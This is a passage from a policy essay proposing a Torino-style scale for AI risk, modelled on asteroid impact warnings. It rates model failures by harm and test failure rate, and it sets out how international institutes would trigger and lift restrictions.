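This reply is right about an uncontrolled system, and it gives each country good reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. It supports warnings and shared safety methods, which require little sacrifice. It is a much weaker argument that the two countries will slow down together, because each may think its own engineers can keep control and secure the benefits. A government might accept a 5% chance of disaster for those benefits, but none would accept a 5% chance of an asteroid impact, which offers no benefits.

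The comparison therefore works best for people who already agree with Tegmark about the danger. It would do little to persuade Trump, who doubts that the danger exists.

### What a scale for AI would need

A Torino scale for AI would first need an agreed measure of severity. An asteroid's size and speed are a good guide to the damage it would do, but the size of an AI model is a poor one. The scale could instead rate severity by the harm a particular failure would cause outside the laboratory, and probability by how often that failure occurs in an agreed test. Both are much easier to estimate than the chance of human extinction.

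Here is one possible version, with illustrative values:

| Harm if the failure happened outside the test | Under 1% of test runs | 1–10% of test runs | Over 10% of test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organization, which can recover | No action | Notify the other government | Notify the other government |
| Hospitals, power or banks across a region | Notify | Joint review | Delay release |
| Several countries, or permanent harm | Joint review | Delay release | Stop internal use as well |

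If a failure that could close hospitals across a region occurred in 4% of test runs, it would lead to a joint review. Officials would have to agree in advance how to classify each failure. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a delay by arguing that hospitals would recover quickly.

The estimates should come from at least three institutes, for example one American, one Chinese and one from a third country. Each would run the test itself and publish its method. Suppose the threshold was a failure rate of 1%, and the institutes found rates of 0.5%, 2% and 3%. If all three had to agree, the institute that found 0.5% could block a response. If any one of them could trigger a response, a government could use its institute to hold back a rival's model. Requiring two out of three would avoid both problems, although the third country would often have the deciding vote. The institutes could also compare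 their methods when their results differed, as the asteroid centres did in January 2025.

The response would have to be more automatic than SMPAG's. A few months' delay in planning a mission did little harm, but a developer could release a model or let it run thousands of agents in that time. The agreed response should therefore begin as soon as two institutes report a result above the threshold, and continue until two of them find that the risk has fallen.

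The asteroid system also has a rule for ending an alarm, and an AI scale would need one too. At its February meeting, IAWN decided to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1% or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. A developer that repaired its model should be able to get a new test quickly and, if the model passed, a public all-clear. Companies would have less reason to hide a bad result if they knew how to get the restriction lifted.
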